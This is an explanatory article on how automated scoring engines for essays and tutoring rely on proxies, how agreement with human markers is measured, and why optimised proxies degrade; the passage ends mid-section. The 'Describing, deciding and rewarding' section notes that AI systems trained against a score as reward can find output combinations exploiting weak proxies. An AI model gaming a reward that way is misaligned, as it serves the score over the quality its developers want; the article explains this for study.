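# Proxy distortion in the automated scoring of essays, teaching and conversation

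## What does an automated quality score measure?

Automated scoring uses computer programs to rate the quality of essays, lessons and conversations. Any program that does this is called a scoring engine. Testing companies have used automated scoring on student writing for decades, and software developers now also use it on the replies of chatbots and automated tutors. A scoring engine uses properties that a computer can calculate, such as the length of a text or the number of listed criteria it meets. The people who read the score usually want to know something harder to measure, such as whether an argument is sound or whether a student has learned anything.

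### An essay and a tutoring exchange

Suppose a ninth-grade student has to write on whether schools should ban mobile phones, and hands in this:

> Schools should ban phones. A message can arrive in the middle of a lesson, and then nobody listens to the teacher. When France banned phones, every student in the country passed the final exam. Therefore a ban would definately help us to concentrate.

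A program can find that the essay has 43 words in four sentences, two commas, one "therefore" and one misspelling, and that its words average 4.7 letters. A teacher, though, wants to know whether the student can build an argument. The essay's second sentence gives a real reason. The third looks like evidence, but the student made it up.

Suppose a younger student asks an automated tutor whether one half plus one third makes two fifths. The tutor replies that this was a good try, that the fractions need a common denominator, and that the answer is five sixths. The student thanks the tutor and clicks the thumbs-up. A program can count the messages, the words of praise and the thumbs-up, and it can check that five sixths is correct. But the teacher wants to know whether the student could add one quarter and one fifth tomorrow without the tutor, and the transcript doesn't show that.

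In educational measurement, the construct is the quality that an assessment's designers want to measure. In the first example it is skill in written argument, and in the second it is how well the tutor helps a student to learn. A proxy is something measurable that people use in place of the construct because the two usually go together. Strong writers tend to write more in the time allowed, so word count can serve as a proxy for writing skill. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, that a marker uses to award points. For the essay, it might list a clear position, reasons, evidence and correct spelling.

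A proxy can fail in two ways. The score may depend on a construct-irrelevant feature, which is a property outside the construct. Padding is the standard example in essays, and flattery could be one in tutoring if it earns a thumbs-up. The score may also leave out part of the construct, which is called construct under-representation. A score built from word counts and spelling under-represents argument, because the false claim about France does not lower the student's score.

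Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on what the test is meant to measure. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) studied a test in which students read about a situation, such as two friends quarrelling over a group project, and write how they would handle it. The designers wanted to measure collaboration and similar skills, so spelling was not supposed to affect the scores. When Walsh and Ivan added random character errors to the answers, average scores barely moved until the errors affected more than about 30 per cent of the characters. The same result would be a serious defect in a writing exam that assesses spelling.

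Better proxies track the intended quality more closely, but still imperfectly. *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026) describes a scorer for replies to beginners' questions. An expert writes a model answer, and a large language model (LLM) marks each reply from 0 to 5 for how well it covers the expert's core teaching points. The fractions tutor would probably score well, since its reply names the common denominator and gives the right sum. Coverage of teaching points is surely closer to good teaching than a thumbs-up is, but the mark measures only the reply, and the student could still fail the next sum.

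### Page's trins and proxes

The distinction between a quality and its measurable stand-in is as old as automated essay scoring. In December 1964, Ellis Page of the University of Connecticut began Project Essay Grade, the first sustained attempt to grade essays by computer. He coined two words for this distinction in his 1967 paper *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*. A "trin" is a variable of intrinsic interest to a human judge, such as the aptness of a writer's word choice. A "prox" is a variable the computer measures as an approximation or correlate of a trin, such as the proportion of words not on a stored list of common words.

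Page was open about settling for proxes. *Automated Evaluation of Writing* (Beigman Klebanov and Madnani, 2020), a retrospective by two researchers at the testing organisation ETS, traces his reasoning to an earlier paper, from 1966. In it, Page argued that nobody understood the psychology of essay marking well enough to write it into a program. He said that people could talk about their judgements with authority, but that their explanations proved vague when anyone tried to turn them into code.

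In 1961, Diederich and colleagues asked 53 readers from several professions to sort student essays in order of merit, and deliberately gave them no definition of merit. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani report that the readers fell into five groups, which prioritised ideas, form, flavour, mechanics and wording respectively. Findings like these later led to the scoring rubrics that human markers use today. A rubric is therefore partly a compromise between people who disagreed about what good writing is, and the quality that an essay score is meant to measure has never been entirely settled.

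Page also used teachers' judgements of overall quality in place of the trins, the intrinsic qualities of an essay. In his first trial, at least four teachers judged each of 272 high-school essays, and the program's target became the teachers' opinion of the essay. Page claimed that the machine had succeeded if one accepted expert ratings as the goal.

### Regression on hand-made features

The oldest design of scoring engine still follows Page's procedure. Experts mark a sample of essays. Developers choose features that might correlate with the marks and write code to measure them. Regression, a standard statistical method, then finds the feature weights that minimize the total squared difference between predicted and human marks across the sample. To score a new essay, the program measures its features, multiplies each by its weight and adds up the results.

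Page used 30 features, and together they correlated at .71 with the teachers' judgements. Some of them show how the weighting works:

| Feature | Correlation with teachers' marks | Weight in the regression |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in word length | .53 | .30 |
| Average word length | .51 | .12 |
| Common words | −.48 | −.07 |
| Commas | .34 | .09 |
| Length of essay in words | .32 | .32 |
| Spelling errors | −.21 | −.13 |

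The weights are standardised so that readers can compare them. Each shows how much the predicted mark changes with one feature while the others stay fixed. Average word length correlated closely with the teachers' marks but received a small weight, because it overlaps with the variation in word length and the count of common words. Essay length overlapped less with the other features and received the largest of the 30 weights, though no teacher had decided that length should matter most. Page also noted that his programs had largely ignored word order, which every human reader depends on.

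A toy version with three features and invented weights, on a scale of 1 to 6, gives the essay on phones its score:

score = −2.0 + 0.02 × words + 0.9 × letters per word − 0.3 × misspellings

The essay has 43 words, 4.7 letters per word and one misspelling, so its score is −2.0 + 0.86 + 4.23 − 0.3 = 2.79, which rounds to 3. If the student corrects "definately", the score rises to 3.09, still a 3. If the student then pastes a second copy of the corrected essay below the first, the word count doubles to 86, the average word length stays the same, and the score rises to 3.95, a 4. If the student instead changes only the original essay's claim about France, replacing it with a true one of the same length, the score stays at 2.79.

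The regression is fitted to the marks that particular readers gave particular essays. Ben-Simon and Bennett, in *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, objected that the weights are usually set by statistics alone, often separately for each essay question, with no theory of good writing behind them. Such weights are the best ones for predicting the marks of one group of readers. The practical effect is visible in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), where the share of misspelled words helped to predict experts' marks for ninth-grade essays but was only weakly related to their marks for twelfth-grade essays.

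Proxies enter this design through the features developers choose, and some features are better than others. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani point out that a program can detect misspellings more or less directly. For the organisation of an essay, developers can have people annotate many examples and train a program to imitate the annotations, which gives a measure somewhere between a prox and a trin. For other criteria, nobody has found a reliable way to instruct annotators, so developers use a plain proxy, such as the rarity of a writer's words as a measure of their aptness. Attali and Burstein, describing ETS's own engine in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, concede in Page's terms that such systems do not read or understand essays as people do, and use correlates of the qualities that human markers may judge directly.

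### A transformer fine-tuned on human marks

The second design uses a transformer instead of features picked by people. A transformer is a neural network that represents each word of a text as a long list of numbers, which depend on the surrounding words. Developers first train it on a huge body of unmarked text to predict missing or following words. *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models* (Ormerod and Kehat, 2025) describes how they then turn it into a scoring engine. They replace the final layer, which predicts words, with one that has an output for each possible score. The new layer starts with random values, and training on marked essays then adjusts the network until it assigns high probability to the mark that the human marker gave.

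The target is still a human mark, as it was for Page's engine, but any regularity in the text can now help to predict that mark, whether or not a developer would have thought of it or approved of it. If long essays got high marks in the training sample, length can affect the score even if no developer chose it as a feature. Walsh and Ivan cite an experiment by Ravindran and Choi in which pasting a second copy of an essay below the first changed the scores of a transformer-based engine by 0.93 points on average, on a scale of 1 to 6. A critic of Page's engine could look up the weight on length, but Bruno and Becker (2025) write in *Explainable Writing Scores via Fine-grained, LLM-Generated Features* that transformer-based engines have hundreds or thousands of internal features, which nobody can interpret directly.

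Cutting off the end of an essay is a cruder kind of under-representation. Many popular transformers accept at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and developers commonly discard the rest. Ormerod and Kehat doubt that an engine can model the organisation of an essay whose ending it never receives. Yet in their own comparison, a model with the 512-token limit agreed with human marks almost as well as the best model with a longer window. Their quadratic weighted kappas (QWK), on which 1 is perfect agreement, were 0.790 and 0.798. Agreement was therefore barely lower despite the loss of material that the rubric depends on, though this may be partly because many of the essays were short enough to fit, since the average in the training set was 376 words.

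### An LLM judge with a rubric

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score or compare texts or conversations. The prompt contains instructions and the text to be scored, usually with a rubric and sometimes with a few marked examples, and the model generates a score in reply. A developer can set one up in an afternoon without any marked essays.

Prompting a model for scores removes the one link to human ratings that the older designs had. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024), in *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, observe that a prompted model has no explicit connection to those ratings unless someone fine-tunes it on them. It was trained to predict text and then to produce replies that people find useful, so its scores rest on whatever associations between kinds of writing and kinds of praise it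 learned in training. The developer who writes the prompt usually knows little about the training data, and proxies can enter the scores from that data without anyone having chosen or fitted them.

Including a rubric in the prompt may not make a model score each criterion separately. *Inside the Scorer* (2026) examined 25 openly available language models on English writing tasks that people had already marked. It tested whether each rubric criterion has its own representation inside the model, and whether one can shift that representation without affecting the others. For longer essays the criteria were partly separable, but shifting one still affected others, even in the seven models whose scores agreed best with human raters. A model can therefore produce plausible overall scores without representing the criteria independently. These were fairly small base models, with at most about ten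 billion parameters and no later training to follow instructions, so the result may not carry over to the large commercial models that testing companies would use as judges.

Several groups have responded with a mixed design, in which an LLM measures the features and a regression weights them. Bruno and Becker, who work for the testing company Pearson, took the five elements of an American school standard for narrative writing and had an LLM turn each into a scale from 0 to 4. Three small LLMs then scored eighth-grade stories on the five scales, and a regression for each model found the weights that best predicted human marks. With GPT-4o Mini, narrative technique carried 34 per cent of the weight on average and descriptive language 8 per cent. With Gemma 7B, descriptive language carried 47 per cent and the quality of the conclusion 1 per cent. The main advantage of the design is that a writing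 teacher who knows no statistics can look at the Gemma weights and object to them.

The labels on the features need checking. Bruno and Becker had no human marks for the five elements, and an earlier study of theirs had found only low to modest agreement between people and LLMs on similar scores. A number labelled "narrative technique" may partly reflect vocabulary or a general impression of the story. Old proxies can also reappear alongside an LLM's judgements. *TRATES* (Eltanbouly, Albatarni and Elsayed, 2025) uses an LLM to turn a rubric into questions, such as how well the essay establishes a clear thesis, and to answer each with high, medium or low. A regression then combines these answers with word counts, readability formulas and punctuation counts. Many of these added features resemble the proxies Page used, although the LLM's answers contributed most to the regression's accuracy.

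Walsh and Ivan's engine is also of the mixed type, and it avoided some of the old weaknesses. They altered 545 answers and rescored them. The original answers averaged 3.11 on a scale of 1 to 5. Pasting a second copy of the answer after the first lowered the average to 2.82, while adding one stock sentence about approaching the situation respectfully and without judgement raised it to 3.28. That gain is small, and a promise of respect is somewhat relevant to the construct, but a student can memorise the sentence without having the skill. Walsh and Ivan both work for the company that runs the test, and they examined one engine on one assessment. Still, their results suggest that choosing features carefully can stop an engine from rewarding length alone.

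### Describing, deciding and rewarding

How much a loose proxy matters depends on how people use the score. In *Validity*, an essay that shaped modern testing theory, Messick (1987) separated the interpretation of a test from its use and held that both need justification. The professional standards for testing in the United States now join the two, defining validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use (Shepard, 2016). On this view, the same scoring engine can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another.

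The mildest use of a score is to describe essays. A teacher might run 30 essays through an engine to see which students need attention first. Nobody gains by raising the scores, so length and skill stay related roughly as they were when the developers fitted the weights. The score of 3 for the essay on phones is then a fair first guess, and the teacher will find the essay's false claim when reading it.

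A proxy is more likely to be distorted when its scores are used to make decisions. If a 4 means a pass, the student has a reason to paste in the second copy. Page foresaw this problem and asked whether a shrewd student could "just put in the proxies". He mainly wanted to relieve teachers of marking, but Beigman Klebanov and Madnani note that the most visible use of the technology became standardised testing, where the stakes are often high. However, test-takers are limited in what they can exploit because they get few attempts and seldom know the scoring weights.

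Those limits largely disappear when developers use a score as a reward, repeatedly adjusting an AI system so that its output scores higher. The system can make a vast number of attempts and gets a score after each, so training can find combinations that no student would try. Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people aim at it, applies most strongly here. A weak proxy is easy to exploit. Under the toy formula, forty correctly spelled eight-letter words, in any order and on any subject, score −2.0 + 0.8 + 7.2 = 6.0, the top mark, with three fewer words than the student used.

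## Does agreement with human markers show that a score is valid?

Developers usually defend a scoring engine by showing that its marks agree with human marks. The check takes little work, since the human marks often exist already, and an engine that marks at random will fail it. An engine that relies on length and vocabulary may still pass, because in many samples human marks rise with both. The strength of the evidence from a pass depends on the measure of agreement and the quality of the human marks.

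### Quadratic weighted kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of essays to which human and machine give the same mark. It counts small and large disagreements the same, and two scorers who give almost every essay a 3 will often match by chance. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) gives more weight to larger disagreements and corrects for chance agreement. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the level of agreement expected by chance, and it can fall below 0.

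*DSBench* (2024), a benchmark for data-science programs, sets out the calculation for an essay-scoring competition. It compares two tables. In the observed table, O(i, j) is the number of essays to which the human gave mark i and the machine gave mark j. The expected table, E, has the counts one would expect if each scorer used every mark as often as before but the two sets of marks were unrelated. Both tables have the same total. Each cell carries a penalty, w, that grows with the square of the disagreement, and N is the number of marks on the scale:

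w(i, j) = (i − j)² / (N − 1)²

QWK = 1 − (sum of w × O) / (sum of w × E)

The divisor (N − 1)² cancels, so QWK can be calculated from the squared differences alone. Suppose humans give three essays 2, 3 and 4, and the machine gives them 3, 4 and 5. Each machine mark is one point higher, so the observed squared differences add up to 3. The chance figure comes from pairing every human mark with every machine mark. The squared differences for these nine pairs add up to 21, which scales down to 7 for three essays. QWK is therefore 1 − 3/7, or 0.57. The correlation between the two sets of marks is 1.0, because correlation is unaffected by the machine's leniency, its tendency to mark higher than the reference.

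If humans give 1, 3 and 5, and the machine gives 2, 3 and 4, the observed differences add up to 2 and the chance figure is 10, so QWK is 0.80. Correlation is again 1.0. On the usual verbal scale, which *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) repeats, 0.80 counts as "almost perfect" agreement. Yet the machine has marked the worst essay too high and the best too low, a pull towards the middle known as central tendency bias.

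| Human marks | Machine marks | Correlation | QWK | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 1.0 | 0.57 | Every essay one mark too high |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2, 3, 4 | 1.0 | 0.80 | Worst essay too high, best too low |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2, 4, 6 | 1.0 | 0.84 | Every essay one mark too high |

The scoring error is the same in the top and bottom rows, but the essays in the bottom row vary more in quality, and QWK rises from 0.57 to 0.84. A developer can therefore get a higher QWK from the same engine by testing it on a more varied set of essays.

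QWK also equals twice the covariance of the two sets of marks (how much they move together), divided by the sum of their variances plus the squared gap between their averages. An engine that gives every essay the same mark has no covariance with the human marks, so its QWK is 0. Compressing the marks lowers QWK much less. An engine that ranks essays perfectly but halves each human mark's distance from the average still has a QWK of 0.80.

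*Beyond Holistic Scores* notes that QWK has known limits, including that it depends on the distribution of scores, and adds that its fixed penalty for disagreement need not match what the levels of a rubric mean. A one-point disagreement counts the same at the pass mark as anywhere else. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), a study of graduate students' academic English, found that human and LLM marks both clustered around their averages, which can make QWK misleading, so it also reported the share of marks that were within one point of each other. That measure can mislead too, because two markers who give only 3s and 4s will be within one point of each other on every essay.

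### The OPRAISE study

OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment*, published in May 2026 by a team led from the University of Cambridge, tested three LLMs on 761 psychology essays. The 125 students who volunteered the essays had submitted them for assessment between 2022 and 2025. Cambridge students contributed 133, Nottingham students 172 and Manchester Metropolitan students 456. Examiners had already marked the essays from 0 to 100, and the researchers used these marks as the standard.

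GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash then marked the essays. The researchers tried 27 prompts with each model. Each prompt included the full rubric, a summary of the grade boundaries or no criteria. Some prompts also described the usual distribution of marks, with or without a warning against bunching them in the middle. Depending on the prompt, the model gave a mark directly, made separate judgements and combined them, or chose a grade band and then a mark within it. The researchers kept the best prompts and combined the three models into an ensemble, a weighted average in which more accurate models counted for more.

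| University | Same degree band | Average difference in marks | QWK | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

The degree bands are First, Upper Second, Lower Second, Third and Fail. The QWK at Cambridge was close to what the researchers would expect between two human markers, and it was lower at the other two universities.

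According to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, the researchers suspect that the range of grades explains the differences. The range was narrowest at Cambridge, where students wrote every essay in an invigilated exam, and widest at Manchester Metropolitan, where every essay was coursework. A narrow range makes it easier to hit the right band, but it normally lowers QWK, as the worked cases show. Yet Cambridge had the highest QWK of the three, so something else must have helped there, perhaps more consistent human marking or the exam format.

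All three models showed central tendency bias. On average, every model gave several points less than examiners to an essay they had marked at 75, a solid First, and several points more to one they had marked at 50, a low Lower Second. Human and machine marks matched in the upper 50s to low 60s. The researchers also measured how much of the spread of human marks each model preserved, with 1.0 meaning all of it. The values ranged from 0.47 for Gemini at Cambridge to 0.82 for Claude at Nottingham, so the most compressed marks came from the university where human and machine marks agreed most. Averaging the models' marks did not help, because all three had the same bias.

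This can change students' results. Suppose an engine keeps six tenths of each essay's distance from a mark of 60. A 75 becomes a 69, one mark short of a First, and a 35 becomes a 45, which turns a fail into a pass at the usual pass mark of 40. QWK detects this poorly, since an engine that ranked essays perfectly but preserved only 0.47 of the spread in human marks could still reach a QWK of 0.77.

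Any uncertain marker is likely to compress marks somewhat, because staying near the average keeps errors small when you can't tell how good an essay is. The team also selected its prompts for small errors, as Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues explain in a companion paper, *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific* (2026). They used root mean squared error (RMSE), a typical error size that gives large misses extra weight, and compared each model with a rule that gives every essay the average mark of its group. At the three unnamed universities, the rule's RMSE was 6.95, 11.44 and 7.02 marks. The best combinations of model and prompt achieved 5.84, 9.74 and 6.40, so reading the essays reduced the error by only 9 to 16 per cent. The worst combinations did worse than the rule, at 10.94, 13.89 and 10.19. Even the gains from the best combinations are probably overstated, because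 Corsi and colleagues picked those combinations on the same essays they used to measure them.

The OPRAISE researchers also measured each essay's length, range of vocabulary, sentence complexity and use of words that connect ideas. All four had small but statistically significant relationships with the AI marks, and vocabulary had the strongest. Their relationships with the human marks on the same essays were broadly negligible. Nobody had fitted these models to reward long essays or rare words, yet their marks were related to much the same proxies that Page's regression used in the 1960s. Part of the contrast may be due to random error in the human marks, which would weaken their relationship with any feature. But the possibility that better essays simply have richer vocabulary does not easily explain the pattern, because the examiners' marks would then have been related to vocabulary too.

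The models agreed with each other far more than with the examiners. QWK was above 0.74 for every pair of models, and the intraclass correlation, another measure of consistency between markers, was 0.91 for the three together, but all three gave the same degree band to only 56 per cent of the essays. When the researchers had 100 essays marked again over five days, Gemini repeated 99 per cent of its marks exactly, Claude 98 per cent and GPT-5.4 84 per cent. All three models undermark the best essays and respond to similar surface features, so their agreement should not be treated as that of three independent markers.

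Several limits affect how far the study's figures can be trusted. It covered one subject and relied on volunteers. It used marks from routine examining as its standard, and without a fresh panel of independent markers, it is unclear how much of the disagreement came from the examiners. The researchers also used 153 of the essays to choose their prompts, then included those essays in the reported results. Corsi and colleagues say that roughly 50 came from each university, which would mean that more than a third of the Cambridge essays helped to choose the prompts. This may have raised the Cambridge figures most. The team has not yet reported separate results for the essays it did not use to choose prompts.

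### Agreement across other studies

The uneven results at three universities are consistent with other research. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025 in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*. In the 38 studies for which they recorded QWK, values ranged from 0.00 to 0.97. Most were above 0.30, but many fell short of 0.70, a benchmark ETS researchers proposed for agreement between automated and human scores. Values also varied widely within single studies, such as one by Lee and colleagues in which QWK ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, the prompt and the set of essays.

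Li and colleagues did not calculate an overall average, because the studies reported their results too differently. Some gave the full range of values and others only the best one, so published figures probably overstate how well the technology agrees with human markers. The evidence is also old for this field. Of the 65 studies, 32 used GPT-4, 22 used GPT-3.5, five used Claude and three used Gemini. Most of the studies (55) used language-learning tasks, and only seven used essays written to show knowledge of a subject. High agreement on a language test is weak evidence that an engine can tell a sound psychology essay from a fluent, empty one.

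The most favourable results come from a different method, comparative judgement, in which a judge reads two pieces of writing and decides which is better. Software combines many such decisions into a scale. No More Marking, a British company that sells this service to schools, already used the method with human judges and extended it to LLMs after finding LLMs' marking with rubrics disappointing. The company reports in *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* that LLMs using rubrics made large, inexplicable errors even when overall agreement looked good.

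Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could ‘revolutionise’ assessment* reports the company's 2025 trial, in which 5,251 Year 7 pupils (aged 11 to 12) from 44 schools wrote about improving the environment. The AI agreed with 81 per cent of 3,640 human decisions. In the company's previous assessment of the same year group, human judges agreed with each other 87 per cent of the time. Most disagreements between the AI and human judges were over pieces of similar quality. When teachers reviewed some of the largest disagreements, they accepted that handwriting had biased them or that they had clicked the wrong button.

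Later results from a much larger sample were similar. No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports 83 per cent agreement with 133,983 human decisions on about 70,000 pieces of writing. On a scale from about 300 to 700 points, half of the disagreements involved pieces no more than 15 points apart, and only 324 involved a gap of more than 80. The Research Schools Network's *Why teachers are embracing No More Marking's AI tool* reports 77 per cent agreement in history, where pupils' knowledge matters more.

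These percentages need careful interpretation because guessing would match 50 per cent of decisions between two pieces, and any competent judge will get the easy pairs right. No More Marking checks whether the teacher chose the piece with the higher final score, which combines many judgements, mostly by AI. Combining judgements removes much of the random error, so the 81 per cent does not measure how often one AI decision would match one teacher's on the same pair.

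The trial did include one check beyond agreement on the same scripts. For 2,297 pupils, the scores correlated at 0.65 with those from a similar assessment the previous September. Two earlier assessments with human judges, in May and September, had correlated at 0.58. The AI was therefore measuring something stable about the pupils, not just quirks of one script. That could be writing ability, but a pupil who writes long, fluent pieces in September will probably do so again months later, and a judge who overvalued fluency would score both pieces highly.

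### The case for agreement as evidence

People who accept agreement as sufficient evidence point to the failings of human marking. Markers tire, differ in taste and react to handwriting. OPRAISE notes that two human markers of essays often agree only moderately, which limits how closely any machine can agree with them. On this view, schools and universities that accept marks from one examiner have no good reason to reject a machine that agrees with examiners about as well as examiners agree with each other. It would also be odd to demand a theory of good writing from the machine when the 53 readers in Diederich's 1961 study could not agree on one.

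No More Marking says that after nearly 200,000 pieces of writing, all of the really big disagreements between teachers and AI had turned out to be human errors. The handwriting cases do count in the machine's favour, because handwriting is irrelevant to the quality of an argument. But inspecting disagreements can only reveal errors that one side made and the other did not. If teachers and AI both overrate a confident essay built on a false claim, their scores agree and this check misses the error.

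### Agreement for different reasons

Critics of this view point out that two scorers can give the same mark for different reasons. A teacher might give the essay on banning phones a 3, the same mark the toy formula gives, because one good reason partly makes up for the invented fact about France. The two scorers agree exactly, but only the teacher would raise the mark if the student replaced the invented fact with a true one.

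The dispute intensified after an unpublished 2012 study by Shermis and Hamner was widely publicized for the claim that machines scored student essays as accurately as human readers. In *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, Perelman (2024) objects that Shermis and Hamner never said what construct they were measuring, and that half of their samples were one-paragraph answers, not essays. In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, Perelman writes that supporters of automated scoring first based their case on close agreement with human graders, but that this proved insufficient.

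Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for England's exam regulator Ofqual, states the critics' point more precisely. She draws on a 2013 framework by David Williamson, which distinguishes four claims a developer might make about an automated score: that it predicts the human mark, complements it by covering some aspects of writing better and others worse, replicates human marking with all its faults, or improves on it. Agreement alone supports only the claim of prediction, because an engine can predict a mark in ways that have nothing to do with good writing. A developer who says that a machine is fairer than teachers is claiming an improvement, and needs evidence other than agreement with teachers' marks.

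The comparison with human disagreement also hides a difference in the kind of error. Williamson cites ETS guidelines which say that gaps between machine and human marks are "not parallel" to gaps between two humans. Suppose two examiners' marks correlate at 0.6 and differ only by random error. By the standard theory of measurement error, each examiner's marks then correlate at about 0.77 (the square root of 0.6) with the average judgement of a very large panel. If a machine's marks correlate at 0.6 with one examiner's, they also correlate at about 0.77 with the panel's average, so the machine seems as good as a human.

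Different examiners have different quirks, so averaging two examiners' marks cancels some of the error. A machine gives the same essay nearly the same mark every time, so averaging repeated marks removes almost none of its error. Its differences from the panel are systematic, and they may affect every student who writes plainly or briefly. Two engines with equal agreement can therefore have very different consequences, and a university cannot tell from the agreement figure which one it has bought.

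Most of the proposed remedies keep agreement but add other evidence. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020) objected that researchers kept improving QWK without checking how their engines handled coherence, facts or vocabulary, and proposed reporting QWK alongside tests on deliberately altered essays. Williamson reports a stricter condition from Bennett and Zhang, who would treat automated and human marks as interchangeable only if the evidence for the human marks were complete and the two sets agreed almost perfectly. They doubted that this would happen in practice. With newer engines, nobody can inspect how the LLM arrives at a mark, so evaluators have to rely more on its agreement with human marks, even though agreement reveals little about the reasons behind a mark.

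The evidence so far supports the critics' view that agreement with human markers does not by itself show that a score is valid. The OPRAISE results from Cambridge show that this problem occurs in practice. The models came close to the expected level of human agreement, but they undermarked the best essays and favoured a wide vocabulary. The defenders are right that human marking deserves the same scrutiny, but poor human marks also weaken the case for a machine if that case rests only on agreement with those marks.

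### Turnitin's argument for classroom tools

A scoring tool for classroom practice may need less proof than one for exams. In *Trustworthy Automated Essay Scoring without Explicit Construct Validity* (2018), West-Smith, Butler and Mayfield of Turnitin argued that such a tool can be trustworthy without explicitly showing that it measures the intended construct. They thought the established way of defending scoring engines, which relied on hand-made features and the methods of high-stakes testing, was a poor fit for newer machine learning and everyday teaching.

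Their example was Turnitin's Revision Assistant, which scores a draft, highlights two relatively strong and two relatively weak sentences, and encourages the student to revise. Its design gives the argument some support, because students can write only on tasks from a fixed library, each with its own rubric, and teachers can see every draft. A wrong score on a practice essay also does far less harm than a wrong exam grade.

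If trust is to come from usefulness in class, though, there should be evidence that the tool helps students learn. Two of the same authors, Mayfield and Butler, provided some in *Districtwide Implementations Outperform Isolated Use of Automated Feedback in High School Writing*, which followed 33 Californian high schools that used Revision Assistant in 2016–17. Where whole school districts adopted it, the pass rate in the state English test rose by 3.3 per cent, compared with 0.7 per cent across the state. Schools that adopted it in isolation did no better than the state average.

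The results offer little support for the validity of the scores. Schools that used the tool more did not improve more, and in a follow-up in Georgia heavier use went with slightly smaller gains. In California, the districts improved significantly in reading, in speaking and in the share of students who reached the top category, but the significant improvements did not include writing, the skill that the tool is meant to develop. Mayfield and Butler acknowledge that the schools chose to take part and were already stronger than average, and they suggest that training and support from the district may explain the gains. Perhaps the tool helped because it got teachers to plan together and students to write more drafts. That would be a good reason to buy it, but it would not show that the tool correctly identifies weak sentences.

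The construct also matters when a practice essay has low stakes. An exam engine gives a mark once, whereas a classroom tool gives students repeated feedback on what to change. If the tool scores long sentences higher for no good reason, it teaches students to write them. *Validity Arguments for AI‐Based Automated Scores* (Ferrara and Qunbar, 2022) is more demanding than the Turnitin paper. It argues that scoring engines should be as transparent and as relevant to the construct as is currently feasible, but concedes that many engines need some obscure features to be accurate.

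Direct evidence about the construct can be obtained for classroom products too. *Evaluating the Construct Validity of an Automated Writing Evaluation System* describes a test of another tool, MI Write, that requires no new human marks. The researchers took 100 persuasive essays by students in grades 7 and 8, shuffled each essay's sentences 30 times, and compared the tool's scores on six traits for the shuffled versions with those for the originals. A score for organisation should fall when the sentences are in random order. If it does not, teachers should not use it to advise students on structure, however closely it agrees with human marks.

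## Why does a proxy get worse when people optimise it?

The students in the OPRAISE study wrote their essays for human examiners, so none of them had a reason to please an LLM. The study's agreement figures apply only to that situation. If the students had known that an LLM would mark them and that it favoured a wide vocabulary, some would have used rarer words, and vocabulary would have become a poorer guide to quality. Optimising a proxy means choosing or changing things to raise it. Economists and social scientists noticed in the 1970s that this tends to weaken the relationship that made the proxy useful.

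### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, gave the best-known version of this observation at a conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had recently begun to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each bank chose the measure of money that had shown the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had targeted. Goodhart's law, as he called it, was that any regularity found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In a first-person account that a blog reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he describes the law as a humorous, throwaway line based on only limited observation.

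Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate their programmes, reached a broader conclusion in the same decade. The more people use a social indicator to make decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, note that Campbell's version arguably came first. One of Campbell's examples was an experiment in Texarkana, where private contractors gave struggling pupils extra teaching and earned more when a pupil's test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to questions that would be on the final test. Campbell thought achievement tests could be good indicators under normal teaching, but lost their value once the scores became the goal.

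The anthropologist Strathern (1997) wrote that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" in *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper on the auditing of British universities. She was restating Goodhart's law, following Keith Hoskin, who had written about accountability a year earlier (McIntyre, 2000). The blog post *goodhart as epistemologist* points out that the popular version replaces "statistical regularity" with "measure".

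These statements make different claims. Goodhart's is about the relationship between two quantities, so for a scoring engine it implies that scores will follow quality less closely. Campbell adds that the activity itself may suffer, as it did when the Texarkana contractors taught answers instead of skills. The first effect can occur without the second, as when students add filler to otherwise unchanged essays, which makes the score less informative but their arguments no worse. Strathern's sentence is the easiest to remember but, taken literally, the least accurate, because it rules out a measure that gets somewhat worse and remains useful.

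### Quality plus padding

A small model shows how much worse a score can get. Suppose an essay's score is the sum of its quality and its padding:

score = quality + padding

Quality and padding both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 1. They are independent, so good writers pad as much as bad ones on average. The score is the sum of the two. Variances (squared standard deviations) add for independent quantities, so the score has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, and its correlation with quality is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

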